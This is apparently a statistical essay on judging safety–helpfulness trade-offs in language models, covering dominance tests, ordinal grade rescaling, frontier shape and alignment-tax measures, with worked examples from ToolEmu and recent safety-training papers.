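Suppose X complies with 0.1% of harmful requests and has a helpfulness score of 80, while Y complies with 1% and scores 85. Neither dominates the other. If a tester tries only 50 harmful requests on each, both models will more likely than not refuse all of them. In that case, Y appears to dominate X, because it is more helpful and seems equally safe. If both had scored 80 for helpfulness, X would have dominated Y, but the two would have looked equal because both refused every request.

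A ceiling can hide dominance only by erasing every advantage the better model has. If that model is still ahead on another axis, it still dominates. A ceiling can create false dominance more easily, because it only has to erase the one advantage that kept the other model on the frontier.

Models often pass nearly every check in a safety test. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports versions of a Llama 3 model that passed over 97.5% of safety checks, though they were often much less helpful. When all the models in a comparison pass at that rate, small differences in safety are hard to see, and which model appears to dominate depends mostly on helpfulness. Testers can use harder requests or more of them. If that isn't possible, they can report a tie at the top as unresolved instead of treating the models as equally safe.

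A grade in the middle of a scale can also cover risks of different severity. ToolEmu gives a safety grade of 1 both to a likely mild risk, such as buying something in the wrong size, and to a possible severe one, such as leaking private data. If one agent mostly takes the first kind of risk and a more helpful agent mostly takes the second, the more helpful agent can dominate by its scores even if most people would consider it less safe.

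### Safer at negligible cost

People often claim that a method makes a model safer with a negligible loss of helpfulness. If helpfulness falls at all, the safer model doesn't dominate the original, which is still on the frontier.

*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) gives a typical result for a method called SafeInfer. One model's general ability fell from 62% to 61.6%. Another model's rate of refusing harmless prompts rose from 17.83% to 20.09%, which the work calls a slight increase. *DiffuGuard* (2025) similarly claims that its safeguard has "no significant negative impact" on a model's general performance. In one of its comparisons, an attack's success rate fell from 98.65% to 51.92%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.68% to 71.65%.

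Most people would probably accept a loss of 0.4 points, and some would accept a loss of three. A precise claim that a loss is negligible has to state a margin, the largest loss that still counts as negligible, preferably before the results are seen. But the margin depends on the scale of the scores. If we square the scores and divide by 100, as we did for the four-model plot, a drop from 62 to 61.6 becomes a loss of 0.49 points and a drop from 90 to 89.6 becomes a loss of 0.72. With a margin of 0.5, only the first loss would now be negligible, although the two were equal before. Small losses also add up, so ten successive methods that each lose 0.4 points lose 4 points in total.

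A developer with only ordinal scores can use a reference model as the floor, for example by claiming the new model is safer than the current one and still more helpful than last year's release. That claim remains true under any monotone rescaling of the scores. It is also easier to interpret than a margin in points if readers know how helpful last year's release was.

### Testing dominance under sampling noise

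Measured scores depend on which prompts the tester used and, often, on random variation in the model's answers. One model's point on a plot may therefore lie above and to the right of another's by chance.

Statisticians have a standard test for this, the intersection–union test. Schoenen, Heussen and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials*, describe its use for drugs that have to improve several outcomes at once. For two models, it works as follows:

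1. Test whether A is more helpful than B, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.
2. Test whether A is safer than B in the same way.
3. Conclude that A dominates B only if both tests pass.

No correction for running two tests is necessary. If A isn't really safer, the safety test passes at most 5% of the time, and both tests can't pass more often than one of them does. (A correction would be necessary if passing either test were enough.)

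In an invented example, each model receives 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless tasks. The standard error of the difference between two rates *p* and *q* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1000 + *q*(1 − *q*)/1000), and the difference is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors.

| | A | B | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 96% | 94% | 2 points | 0.97 | 2.05 |
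| Harmless tasks completed | 81% | 79% | 2 points | 1.79 | 1.12 |

A scores higher on both safety and helpfulness but passes only the safety test, so these results don't establish dominance. If its 2-point lead in helpfulness persisted, about 2,200 tasks per model would be enough for it to pass the helpfulness test too.

It may not be necessary to collect more data. If both models attempted the same tasks, only the tasks on which their results differ are informative. Suppose A alone completed 40 tasks and B alone completed 20. If the models were equally good, we would expect those 60 to split evenly. The ratio is (40 − 20)/√60, or 2.58, so both tests now pass.

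Dominance allows a tie on one axis, but no finite sample can show that two models are exactly equal. In practice, we can instead use a non-inferiority test, which checks that any loss is smaller than a stated margin. *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* notes that the intersection–union test extends easily to non-inferiority tests. In the example, if we treat the samples as separate, the one-sided 95% lower bound on A's advantage in helpfulness is 2 − 1.645 × 1.79, or about −0.94. With a margin of one point, we could therefore conclude that A is safer and not meaningfully less helpful. This conclusion depends on the unit used to measure helpfulness, because the margin is stated in that unit.

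Requiring two passes makes it harder to detect real dominance. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and the two are independent, both will pass only 64% of the time, a figure that *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* gives for drug trials. To bring the chance back to 80% in a typical trial, researchers need 83 patients per group instead of 64, according to *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?*

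Test prompts are often less independent than they look. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, each original request has many translated and reworded versions. Treating every version as separate evidence would have made the results look more certain than they were, so the researchers calculated the uncertainty by drawing whole families of prompts (all the versions of one request) at random 2,000 times, instead of individual prompts. The resulting 95% intervals were about 1.5 to 4 percentage points wide for averages over languages, and wider for English alone, where there were at most 200 original requests.

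Comparing many models requires a correction, because the 28 models on ToolEmu form 378 pairs and some would pass by luck. Plaut gives no confidence intervals for the models' average scores. If the grades have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of an average over 144 tasks is 1/12, and one model must lead another by about 0.19 to pass a one-sided test, ignoring any gain from both models attempting the same tasks. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, GPT-5 leads GPT-5.1 by 0.18 in helpfulness and 0.09 in safety, so it passes neither test. GPT-5 dominates 14 models according to both judges, but only six of them trail it by at least 0.19 on both axes with both judges.

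Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) developed a more demanding test for language models in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*. The test compares whole distributions of scores instead of averages, and accounts for how scores on different metrics depend on one another.

### Two recent methods

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CAST and claims that it "consistently dominates the frontier across all models". A language model contains many attention heads, which pick out the earlier words that are relevant to the current one. CAST estimates which heads would have the most conflict between safety training and general ability, and trains only the quarter with the least. The researchers compared it with training all the heads and with training a random quarter. They also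 tried combining CAST with PCGrad, an existing technique that adjusts training updates when two aims conflict. The table gives average scores for capability and then safety, in percent.

| Model | CAST | All heads | Random quarter | CAST with PCGrad | All heads with PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 61.34, 92.62 | 36.78, 90.61 | 57.81, 94.43 | 64.80, 89.65 | 59.71, 89.76 |
| Qwen | 73.29, 81.50 | 49.91, 88.67 | 70.47, 78.56 | 74.17, 80.38 | 74.14, 77.04 |
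| Mistral | 32.54, 65.14 | 26.07, 73.03 | 30.86, 66.07 | 36.52, 65.37 | 38.59, 58.94 |

Without PCGrad, CAST dominates all-heads training only on Llama. On Qwen and Mistral it preserves more capability but is less safe. It dominates the random quarter only on Qwen. With PCGrad, it dominates all-heads training only on Qwen, and by just 0.03 points of capability. The capability score is the average of four benchmarks, one of which has 500 mathematics problems. If the model with all heads trained had solved one more of those problems in each run, its average would have risen by 0.05 points and CAST would no longer have dominated it.

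The Llama result without PCGrad is much stronger. CAST beats training all heads on each of the seven benchmarks, so rescaling or reweighting them wouldn't change the result. Its 2-point lead in average safety is about 3.2 standard errors, estimated from the sizes of the test sets, and its lead in capability is very large, so CAST passes both one-sided tests. These standard errors leave out variation between training runs, because Cai and colleagues report only averages over three runs. But training all heads was a weak baseline on Llama, where it cut accuracy on the mathematics problems from 87% to 21%. The random quarter did far better, and CAST doesn't dominate it there.

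No other method dominates CAST in any of the three models, with or without PCGrad. The data therefore support the weaker claim that CAST is consistently on the frontier.

*PolicyAlign* (2026) tests whether training models directly on a written safety policy can improve safety while preserving general capabilities. On a small Llama model, the average success rate of harmful requests and attacks fell from 19.32% to 4.73%, and average accuracy on three capability benchmarks rose from 24.74% to 24.82%. The trained model therefore dominates the original on these two averages, although the gain in accuracy is tiny. It also beats its closest rival on both averages, with accuracy 0.05 points higher and an attack success rate of 4.73% against 5.61%. However, the rival was better at mathematics, and one of the safety tests couldn't separate the two models because neither complied with any request in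 it.

The trained model scored 90 and the original scored 92 on another test, which measured how well each model handles harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The trained model dominates the original if the helpfulness axis shows benchmark accuracy. If the axis instead shows willingness to answer harmless questions, the original is more helpful and neither model dominates.

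## Dominance between averages of graded ratings

Many final scores are averages of graded responses. The proof that relabelling preserves dominance covers *model-level rescaling*, which relabels each model's average. *Item-level rescaling* relabels the individual grades before they are averaged, and it can reverse the order of two models.

Suppose a judge grades ten responses from each of two models for safety, on a scale from 0 to 3.

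| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses graded 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Responses graded 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Responses graded 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Responses graded 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean with labels 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Mean with labels 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Labelling the top grade 4 instead of 3 keeps the grades in the same order, but B's average goes from 0.1 below A's to 0.4 above it. If the two models are equally helpful, this change makes B dominate A instead of A dominating B.

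Many published points are averages of this kind. In Plaut's experiments on ToolEmu, each further-trained model's safety score is the mean of 432 grades, from 72 test tasks in each of six training runs. Refusal rates don't have this problem because a yes-or-no test has only two grades. The mean then depends only on the share of responses in the higher grade, so the model with the larger share ranks first whatever numbers are assigned to the grades, as long as the higher grade gets the higher number.

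### When the order of two means is safe

Let *S*(*k*) be the share of a model's responses graded *k* or higher, and let *d*ₖ be the size of the step from grade *k* − 1 to grade *k*. On the original scale every step is 1. The first step counts towards every response graded 1 or higher, the second towards every response graded 2 or higher, and so on. The mean is therefore

label of grade 0 + *d*₁*S*(1) + *d*₂*S*(2) + *d*₃*S*(3).

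To compare two models, we only need the differences between their shares.

| Share of responses graded | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 or higher | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 3 | 0% | 50% | −50 points |

A's lead in the mean is 0.5*d*₁ + 0.1*d*₂ − 0.5*d*₃. This is 0.1 when all three steps are 1, but −0.4 if the last step is 2 instead.

One model's ratings *stochastically dominate* another's if they reach every threshold at least as often and some threshold more often. On a finite scale, A's mean is higher than B's under every increasing relabelling exactly when A's ratings stochastically dominate B's. The proof has two parts:

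1. If A's ratings stochastically dominate B's, none of A's leads is negative and at least one is positive. Every step is positive, so the sum is positive whatever the sizes of the steps.
2. If A leads at one threshold and B at another, we can make the step at A's threshold so large compared with the others that A has the higher mean. Making the step at B's threshold large instead puts B ahead. Both relabellings keep the grades in order.

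The only other possibility is that the two models have identical shares at every threshold, in which case their means are always equal.

Schroeder and Yitzhaki (2015), in *Revisiting the evidence for a cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, prove the same result for continuous scores. They state the condition as a requirement that the cumulative distributions not cross.

### Checking both axes

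The claim that model A dominates model B depends only on the order of the grades if A's ratings stochastically dominate B's on at least one axis, helpfulness or safety, and either dominate B's or have the same distribution on the other. Each axis can then have its own numbering of the grades, as long as the numbering preserves their order and is the same for both models.

This check does not account for whether a model's safe responses are also its helpful ones. Suppose one model gives safe, helpful answers half the time and dangerous, useless ones the other half. Another splits evenly between safe but useless answers and helpful but dangerous ones. Their ratings on each axis can be identical, though few people would consider the models equally good. The multivariate test by Rioux and colleagues accounts for this dependence between safety and helpfulness.

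Published means alone rarely show that one model's grades stochastically dominate another's. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, GPT-5's mean safety grade on ToolEmu was 2.28, which could come from 76% of responses graded 3 and 24% graded 0. A model with a mean of 0.8 might have 80% of its responses graded 1 and 20% graded 0, in which case GPT-5 would get the bottom grade more often. A mean of 2.28 guarantees dominance only over models with means of 0.76 or less, and even Llama 3.1 8B has a mean of 0.90. To establish the order-only claim, readers need the number of responses at each grade.

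### Testing stochastic dominance on a sample

Each threshold turns the grades into yes-or-no results, so the tests for comparing two rates apply. In this invented example, models P and Q each give 500 responses, and the standard errors treat the samples as independent.

| Share of responses graded | P | Q | P's lead | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 1.66 | 3.02 |
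| 2 or higher | 80% | 72% | 8 points | 2.69 | 2.97 |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 4 points | 3.07 | 1.30 |

P's mean is 2.15 and Q's is 1.98, a difference of 2.9 standard errors, so an ordinary test on the means would show P to be safer. But an intersection–union test for stochastic dominance requires P to lead by at least 1.645 standard errors at every threshold, and its lead at the top threshold is too small. If that lead stayed the same size, about 800 responses from each model would be enough for P to pass. Testing both axes takes six such comparisons on scales from 0 to 3 and 18 on scales from 1 to 10, so finer scales make dominance harder to establish.

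A threshold that both models nearly always reach can block the claim indefinitely, because neither model will show a clear lead there. A non-inferiority margin helps here too. The one-sided 95% lower bound on P's lead at the top threshold is 4 − 1.645 × 3.07, or about −1 point, so P passes with a margin of two points. Relabelling the grades doesn't affect this margin, because it is a share of responses, but would affect a margin on the mean. P could still pass with the lower mean if the top step is very large.

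We can also test whether an apparent crossing between two distributions could be due to chance. In the ten-response example, five of B's responses received a 3 and the other five a 0, while none of A's received either. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a one-sided probability of 0.016 for each difference if the models were equally likely to produce such responses. Multiplying by three to correct for searching three thresholds gives 0.049. Both differences are just significant at the 5% level, so ten responses from each model are enough to reject dominance in either direction.

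### Comparing language models by their distributions

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, used stochastic dominance to rank 12 models on following instructions. They applied eight automatic metrics to 5,000 test items. They used weaker kinds of dominance because the distributions of the combined scores gave no clear order.

Second-order stochastic dominance compares the mean of the worst 10% of each model's scores, then the worst 20%, and so on up to the whole sample. One model dominates another if its mean is at least as high at every cut-off and higher at some. In the ten-response example, A has second-order dominance over B. The mean of the five worst grades is 1.2 for A and 0 for B, and A's mean is still 0.1 higher over all ten grades.

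This requires more than the order of the grades. Second-order dominance guarantees that A stays ahead under any relabelling in which no step is larger than the one below it, and the labels 0, 1, 2 and 4 break that rule. This extra assumption is much weaker than assuming equal steps, and it is often reasonable for safety grades, since going from a likely disaster to a likely nuisance usually matters more than going from a small risk to none.

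Nitsure and colleagues also tested "almost" dominance, which tolerates some crossing. For the first-order version, they sorted each model's scores from worst to best, paired them by rank, and squared the gaps. They then calculated what share of the total came from pairs in which the supposedly better model scored lower. This violation ratio is 0 if that model fully dominates and 1 if the other does. With only two models, their relative test favours the one with a ratio below one half.

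The ratio depends on the labels if we calculate it directly from grades. With the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, the ratio for A against B is 0.5/1.3, or 0.38. Replacing the label 3 with 4 raises it to 2/2.8, or 0.71, which changes the test's result from favouring A to favouring B.

To combine metrics, Nitsure and colleagues first replace each score by its percentile among the scores of all the models in the comparison. Percentiles stay the same under any increasing relabelling of the grades, but they can change when another model is added. On percentiles, A's violation ratio against B is 0.43, so A ranks above B. If a third model with ten 3s joins the comparison, the percentile gap between grades 2 and 3 widens, A's ratio against B rises to 0.87, and B ranks above A, even though neither model's grades have changed. A ranking by almost dominance therefore needs a fixed set of models, while full stochastic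 dominance between two models doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison.

Their significance tests also assume continuous scores, but the ratings have only four grades. They estimated sampling error from 1,000 random resamples of the data and corrected for the number of model pairs.

Comparing whole distributions changed how models ranked. Flan-T5, an old model from Google, ranked near last by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, which counts how often a model beats the others but ignores how bad its failures are. Nitsure and colleagues compared the toxicity of five open models, using about 200,000 completions from each. On the combined set of toxic and harmless prompts, first- and second-order rankings agreed, with MPT 30B least toxic and Llama 2 70B most toxic. The choice of text to score affected the rankings more. Falcon 40B ranked fourth when the software scored only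 the model's own words, and second when it also scored the prompt.

### How often averages of ordinal data mislead

*On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* observes that averaging ordinal data, which Stevens noticed among psychologists, is also routine in sociology, economics and medicine. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert items, which are questions with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the answers as if they were on an interval scale. There were 68 such articles, according to *Ordinal Models*, an introduction to the subject.

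Liddell and Kruschke show that analyzing ordinal ratings as if they were metric can produce a difference where none exists, hide a real one, or put two means in the wrong order. Averaging several ordinal items doesn't solve the problem. They don't count how many published results are wrong for this reason.

Schroeder and Yitzhaki counted how often distributions cross. They compared German and non-German residents' satisfaction with seven areas of life over six years, men's and women's satisfaction in the same survey, and mathematics scores in 34 countries on PISA, the international school assessment.

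| Comparison | Pairs of distributions | Pairs that cross |
|---|---|---|
| German and non-German residents | 42 | 24 |
| Men and women | 42 | 41 |
| Countries' mathematics scores | 561 | 273 |

In each pair that crosses, some relabelling reverses the order of the means, but these counts don't show how extreme the relabelling has to be. A crossing far out in one tail may need very lopsided labels to reverse the means, yet it counts as much as a crossing in the middle.

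Some reversals affect well-known results. In the 1990s, West German workers with higher incomes tended to report higher life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. When Schroeder and Yitzhaki shrank the gaps between low grades relative to the gaps between high grades, the estimated effect of income became negative.

Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models, which treat each grade as a slice of an underlying bell curve, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on ordinal models. However, the standard versions of these models assume that the distributions don't cross, so they can't test for crossing. A similar model found a significant difference between German and non-German residents in five of eight years of the German survey, but the actual distributions crossed in three of those five.

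Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that reversals are possible only when an effect differs across the distribution. It does in the ten-response example, where A has fewer of the worst grades than B but also fewer of the best. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) reviews the dispute and cites evidence from Andrew Oswald that people's reports rise almost linearly with what they are reporting, which would make extreme relabellings implausible. But that evidence is about how people answer surveys, so a judge model's safety grades would need separate evidence of how the model spaces them.

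A more radical objection comes from Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*. If each grade covers a range of some continuous quantity, even stochastic dominance between the grades may not fix the order of the underlying means. An example from an earlier draft by Bond and Lang (2014) has two groups of people:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 15% |
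| Pretty happy | 25% | 30% |
| Not too happy | 55% | 55% |

The first group stochastically dominates the second. But if we fit a bell curve to each group, with the same cut-offs at 0 and 1, the means are −0.18 for the first group and −0.14 for the second. Both groups have the same share of people in the bottom grade, but the first has more in the top grade, so its curve has to be wider. Since more than half of each group is in the bottom grade, the wider curve must also have a lower mean to keep that share the same.

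On a three-grade happiness scale, the grades fix the order of the underlying means only if nobody in the happier group chose the bottom grade, nobody in the other group chose the top grade, and the share of the happier group in the top grade is at least as large as the share of the other group in the middle grade. Bond and Lang (2018) examined nine prominent findings about happiness and found that none could be established from the order of the grades alone. They also ranked 59 countries under different assumptions about the shape of the underlying distribution. Nigeria ranked first when happiness was assumed to have a long upper tail and last when it was assumed to have a long lower tail, while Mexico moved only from third to eighth.

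This objection affects claims about the average harm behind the grades, because a single grade can cover harms of very different sizes. A claim that one model's responses reach every grade at least as often as another's is unaffected.

### Anchoring grades to harm

A developer might reply that safety grades aren't arbitrary labels. If each grade corresponds to a known amount of expected harm, the developer can average the harm itself and has no reason to accept other labels.

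Suppose a company reviews its agents' past mistakes and finds that a response graded 0 causes an average loss of $1,000, a 1 causes $200, a 2 causes $50 and a 3 causes nothing. In the ten-response example, model A's responses would cause an average loss of $110 (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 200), and model B's would cause $500. A is much safer than B, even though their mean grades are close (1.6 and 1.5).

The company would have to estimate the sizes of the steps. Showing that higher grades go with less harm isn't enough, because that would be true of any ordinal measure of safety. Bond and Lang point out that test scores predict many outcomes in later life, though they are uncontroversially ordinal measures of achievement. The estimates needn't be exact, because A has the higher mean whenever *d*₃ is less than *d*₁ + 0.2*d*₂. It would be enough to show that going from 2 to 3 prevents no more harm than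 going from 0 to 1.

A grade must also stand for the same average harm in both models. ToolEmu's grade of 1 may not, because it covers both likely mild risks and possible severe ones. If A's 1s were mostly possible severe risks and cost $700 each on average, while B's 0s cost only $600, the company would lose $310 per response with A and $300 with B. The company should check a sample of responses at each grade from each model, instead of relying on one average for all models.

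The result can depend on which harm the company chooses, since an agent that rarely loses money may still leak private data. Bond and Lang raise this problem for happiness, where anchoring the scale to suicide rates might lead to different conclusions from anchoring it to something else. They also ask why researchers who can measure the outcome wouldn't compare groups on it directly. For AI models, a practical reason is that serious harms are rare and a new model has no record of them, so a developer may need to estimate the harm behind each grade from older models and apply those estimates to the new one. That works only if the new model's mistakes at each grade are about as harmful as the old models' mistakes.

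A developer without such estimates can still publish the share of responses at each grade, so readers can apply their own estimates of harm.

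## Claims about slope, curvature and the size of the alignment tax

Model-level rescaling can't change which models dominate which, but it can give a frontier almost any shape. If we list the models on a frontier from most to least helpful, safety rises at every step. We can therefore put them on a straight line, a concave curve or a convex one by rescaling the safety axis alone.

### Straightening a frontier

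Let the helpfulness scores be *h*₁ > *h*₂ > … > *h*ₙ and the safety scores *s*₁ < *s*₂ < … < *s*ₙ. We replace each model's safety score by the helpfulness it has lost compared with the most helpful model:

*g*(*s*ᵢ) = *h*₁ − *h*ᵢ.

Helpfulness falls at every step, so the new safety scores rise and the models stay in the same order. Each model's helpfulness now equals *h*₁ minus its new safety score, so the models all lie on a line with slope −1. Joining the new values with straight segments makes *g* a strictly increasing function over the whole range.

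The same method can produce any other falling curve. We draw the curve we want, read off its safety value at each model's helpfulness, and use that value as the model's new label. The table shows the results for the four ToolEmu models on the frontier with Qwen 3 32B as the judge.

| Model | Helpfulness | Published safety | Straight | Concave | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking, 4-bit | 2.81 | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
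| Qwen 3 14B Thinking | 2.73 | 1.80 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.60 | 2.51 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 2.49 | 2.62 | 0.32 | 0.345 | 0.39 |

The helpfulness lost per unit of safety on each step is then as follows.

| Step | Published | Straight | Concave | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to second model | 1.14 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second to third | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third to fourth | 1.00 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

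These relabellings can look ordinary. If we stretch the straight version to start at 1.73 and end at 2.62, as the published scores do, the labels are 1.73, 1.95, 2.31 and 2.62, and no model's score moves by more than about 0.2 of a grade.

Relabelling the individual grades before averaging can change the order of the averages, but it can't produce every spacing between them, because a scale from 0 to 3 has only three steps to resize.

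### Bargaining over ordinal scores

Economists met the same problem in bargaining theory, where two people have to agree on an outcome and each has a utility score for every outcome. If these scores only rank the outcomes, they are like the two axes of a safety–helpfulness plot. The straightening argument also works for a continuous falling curve, so relabelling the axes can turn any such frontier into any other.

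A relabelling can even leave the frontier where it is and move the points along it. Safra and Samet (2004), in *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players*, illustrate this with a relabelling that moves the first of four points on a curve to the second, the second to the third and the third to the fourth. We can do the same on the line *h* + *s* = 1 by replacing *s* with *s*² and *h* with 1 − (1 − *h*)². Both functions are increasing between 0 and 1, and the new scores still add up to 1, but every point except the two ends moves along the line. For example, the midpoint moves from safety 0.5 and helpfulness 0.5 to safety 0.25 and helpfulness 0.75.

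So we can't tell from order alone which model is the halfway compromise, or where the frontier has a "knee" after which more safety means giving up much more helpfulness. *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2004) cites a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley that with two people, the only bargaining rules unaffected by relabelling are dictatorial ones, which let one person's preferences decide.

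With two axes, the safety ranking of the models on a frontier has to be the reverse of their helpfulness ranking. Adding a third axis, such as speed, lets the rankings fit together in different patterns, and relabelling can't turn one pattern into another. Here is an invented frontier of six models.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| R | 6 | 4 | 2 |
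| X | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 5 |

No increasing relabelling of the scores puts these six models on a flat surface with fixed positive rates of exchange between the axes. On such a surface, some positively weighted sum of the three scores would be the same for all six models, so P, Q and R together would have the same total as X, Y and Z. But on every axis, P, Q and R score 2, 4 and 6 in some order, while X, Y and Z score 1, 3 and 5 in some order. Any increasing relabelling keeps 2 above 1, 4 above 3 and 6 above 5, so P, Q and R always have the higher total.

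With three or more people, relabelling can't turn every frontier into every other. Sprumont's *A note on ordinally equivalent Pareto surfaces* (2000) proves that relabelling a smaller family of surfaces generates all the rest. Shapley found a rule for three people that treats them symmetrically, wastes nothing and depends only on how each person ranks the outcomes, and Safra and Samet extended it to larger groups. These results don't help with the usual two-axis plot, where the bend in a frontier can't by itself support a theory that predicts a particular curve.

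### How slope and curvature change

Suppose a developer can adjust the amount of safety training continuously, so that helpfulness is a smooth function of safety, *h* = *F*(*s*). The slope *F*′(*s*) is negative along a frontier. The second derivative *F*″(*s*) is negative where the curve is concave and positive where it is convex.

We now relabel safety as *u* = *g*(*s*) and helpfulness as *v* = *f*(*h*), where both functions are smooth and have positive derivatives. By the chain rule, the new slope is

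d*v*/d*u* = *f*′(*h*) *F*′(*s*) / *g*′(*s*).

It is still negative, but its size depends on the two relabellings. Differentiating again gives the new second derivative:

d²*v*/d*u*² = [*f*′(*h*)*F*″(*s*) + *f*″(*h*)*F*′(*s*)² − *f*′(*h*)*F*′(*s*)*g*″(*s*)/*g*′(*s*)] / *g*′(*s*)².

If helpfulness keeps its labels, this reduces to

[*F*″(*s*) − *F*′(*s*)*g*″(*s*)/*g*′(*s*)] / *g*′(*s*)².

Because *F*′ is negative, the second term in the brackets has the same sign as *g*″. A relabelling that stretches the upper part of the safety axis more than the lower part has a positive *g*″, so it pushes the curve towards convexity. Squaring the safety grades stretches the axis in this way, which is why it turned the concave four-model frontier convex.

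For a smooth example, let helpfulness be 100 − *s*² for safety scores from 0 to 10.

| Safety label | Helpfulness | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | 100 − *s*² | Concave |
| *u* = *s*² | 100 − *u* | Straight |
| *u* = *s*³ | 100 − *u*^(2/3) | Convex |

On the original axis, the slope is −2*s*, which is zero at *s* = 0. A developer might therefore say that the first small increase in safety does not reduce helpfulness. But if safety is relabelled as *s*², the slope at that point is −1, because the derivative of *s*² is also zero at *s* = 0. A smooth relabelling with a finite, non-zero derivative keeps zero slopes zero and infinite slopes infinite, but an ordinal scale also permits relabellings that do not meet this condition.

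A stronger claim that safety is "free" holds whatever labels the scores are given. If safety rises from 0 to 2 and helpfulness doesn't fall at all, the safer model dominates the original.

### Limiting how far a trade-off can change

People usually believe that the worth of a scale's units has limits. They may think, for example, that no point on the scale is worth less than half or more than twice its face value. Neussel and Stein show what such limits imply for trade-offs.

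Their result concerns the *trade-off bound* of a model on the frontier. With two axes, a bound of *K* means that any other model that gains on one axis loses on the other, and the gain is at most *K* times the loss. Among the 28 models on ToolEmu, with Qwen as the judge, GPT-5.1 has a bound of 1. Only GPT-5 is safer, and it gains 0.11 in safety but loses 0.11 in helpfulness. Every more helpful model loses more in safety than it gains in helpfulness.

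Suppose that the relabellings stretch each axis by a factor of at least *a* and at most *b* at every point, which means that their derivatives lie between *a* and *b*. The new trade-off bound is then at most

(*b*/*a*)*K*.

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2, GPT-5.1's bound can rise from 1 to at most 4, because the gain can double while the loss halves. If only the safety axis changes, the bound can at most double. Neussel and Stein note that their general formula doesn't always give the smallest possible bound.

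The same reasoning can protect a claim that a trade-off gets steeper. If we doubt only the safety scale, and no unit on it is worth more than *r* times as much as another, the ratio between two slopes can change by at most a factor of *r*. On the four-model frontier, the second step was twice as steep as the first, so the claim survives if *r* is less than 2. Straightening the ToolEmu frontier requires a more than sixfold difference between units, since the published slopes range from 0.18 to 1.14. Someone who finds that implausible can reject the straight line without accepting that the scale has equal intervals. (The steepest published slope rests on gaps of 0.07 and 0.08 between two models, so it may be mostly sampling noise anyway.)

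The bound is uninformative if the stretching has no limit, which can happen even with a familiar unit. Neussel and Stein give an abstract example in which every trade-off on a straight frontier is one for one, but replacing one quantity *x* by −1/*x* makes the trade-offs unbounded. Their example fits an attacker who keeps trying if each percentage point of compliance with harmful requests adds one point of helpfulness and safety is measured by the expected number of independent attempts needed for the first success. That number is 1/*x* for a compliance rate of *x*.

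| Reduction in compliance | Helpfulness lost | Expected attempts | Attempts gained per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | 9 points | 10 to 100 | 10 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 0.9 points | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 |

As compliance approaches zero, the number of attempts gained per point lost grows without limit, although the trade-off in percentage points never changes.

### The tax in points and percentages

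*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the alignment tax as a difference between scores, as most researchers do. It proposes a training method, OGPSA, which estimates the directions of change that would affect general abilities and removes them from each safety update. The paper compares OGPSA with ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers and with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

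Their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model give three quite different sizes for the tax, all calculated from the same six capability benchmarks.

| Measure of the tax | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points lost | 3.3 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Loss as a share of the average score | 5.7% | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| Average of the six percentage losses | 16.7% | 19.4% | 0.2% |

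The last row differs so much because of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which the original model scored only 3.33%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that score to 0.79%, a drop of only 2.5 points but a relative decline of 76%.

Sun and colleagues combine safety and capability into one score by averaging the percentage changes on their ten benchmarks. On that measure, OGPSA gains 39.06% and LoRA 36.42%. If we average the changes in points instead, LoRA is slightly ahead, 10.26 to 10.20. One safety benchmark contributes 26 of the 39 percentage points in OGPSA's average gain, because the original model scored only 16% on it. Sun and colleagues advise interpreting the average alongside the individual results because the benchmarks differ so much.

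The individual results support a claim about order alone. OGPSA scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on all six capability benchmarks, so its tax is smaller on each under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. But ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on two of the four safety benchmarks and tied on a third, so neither version dominates the other.

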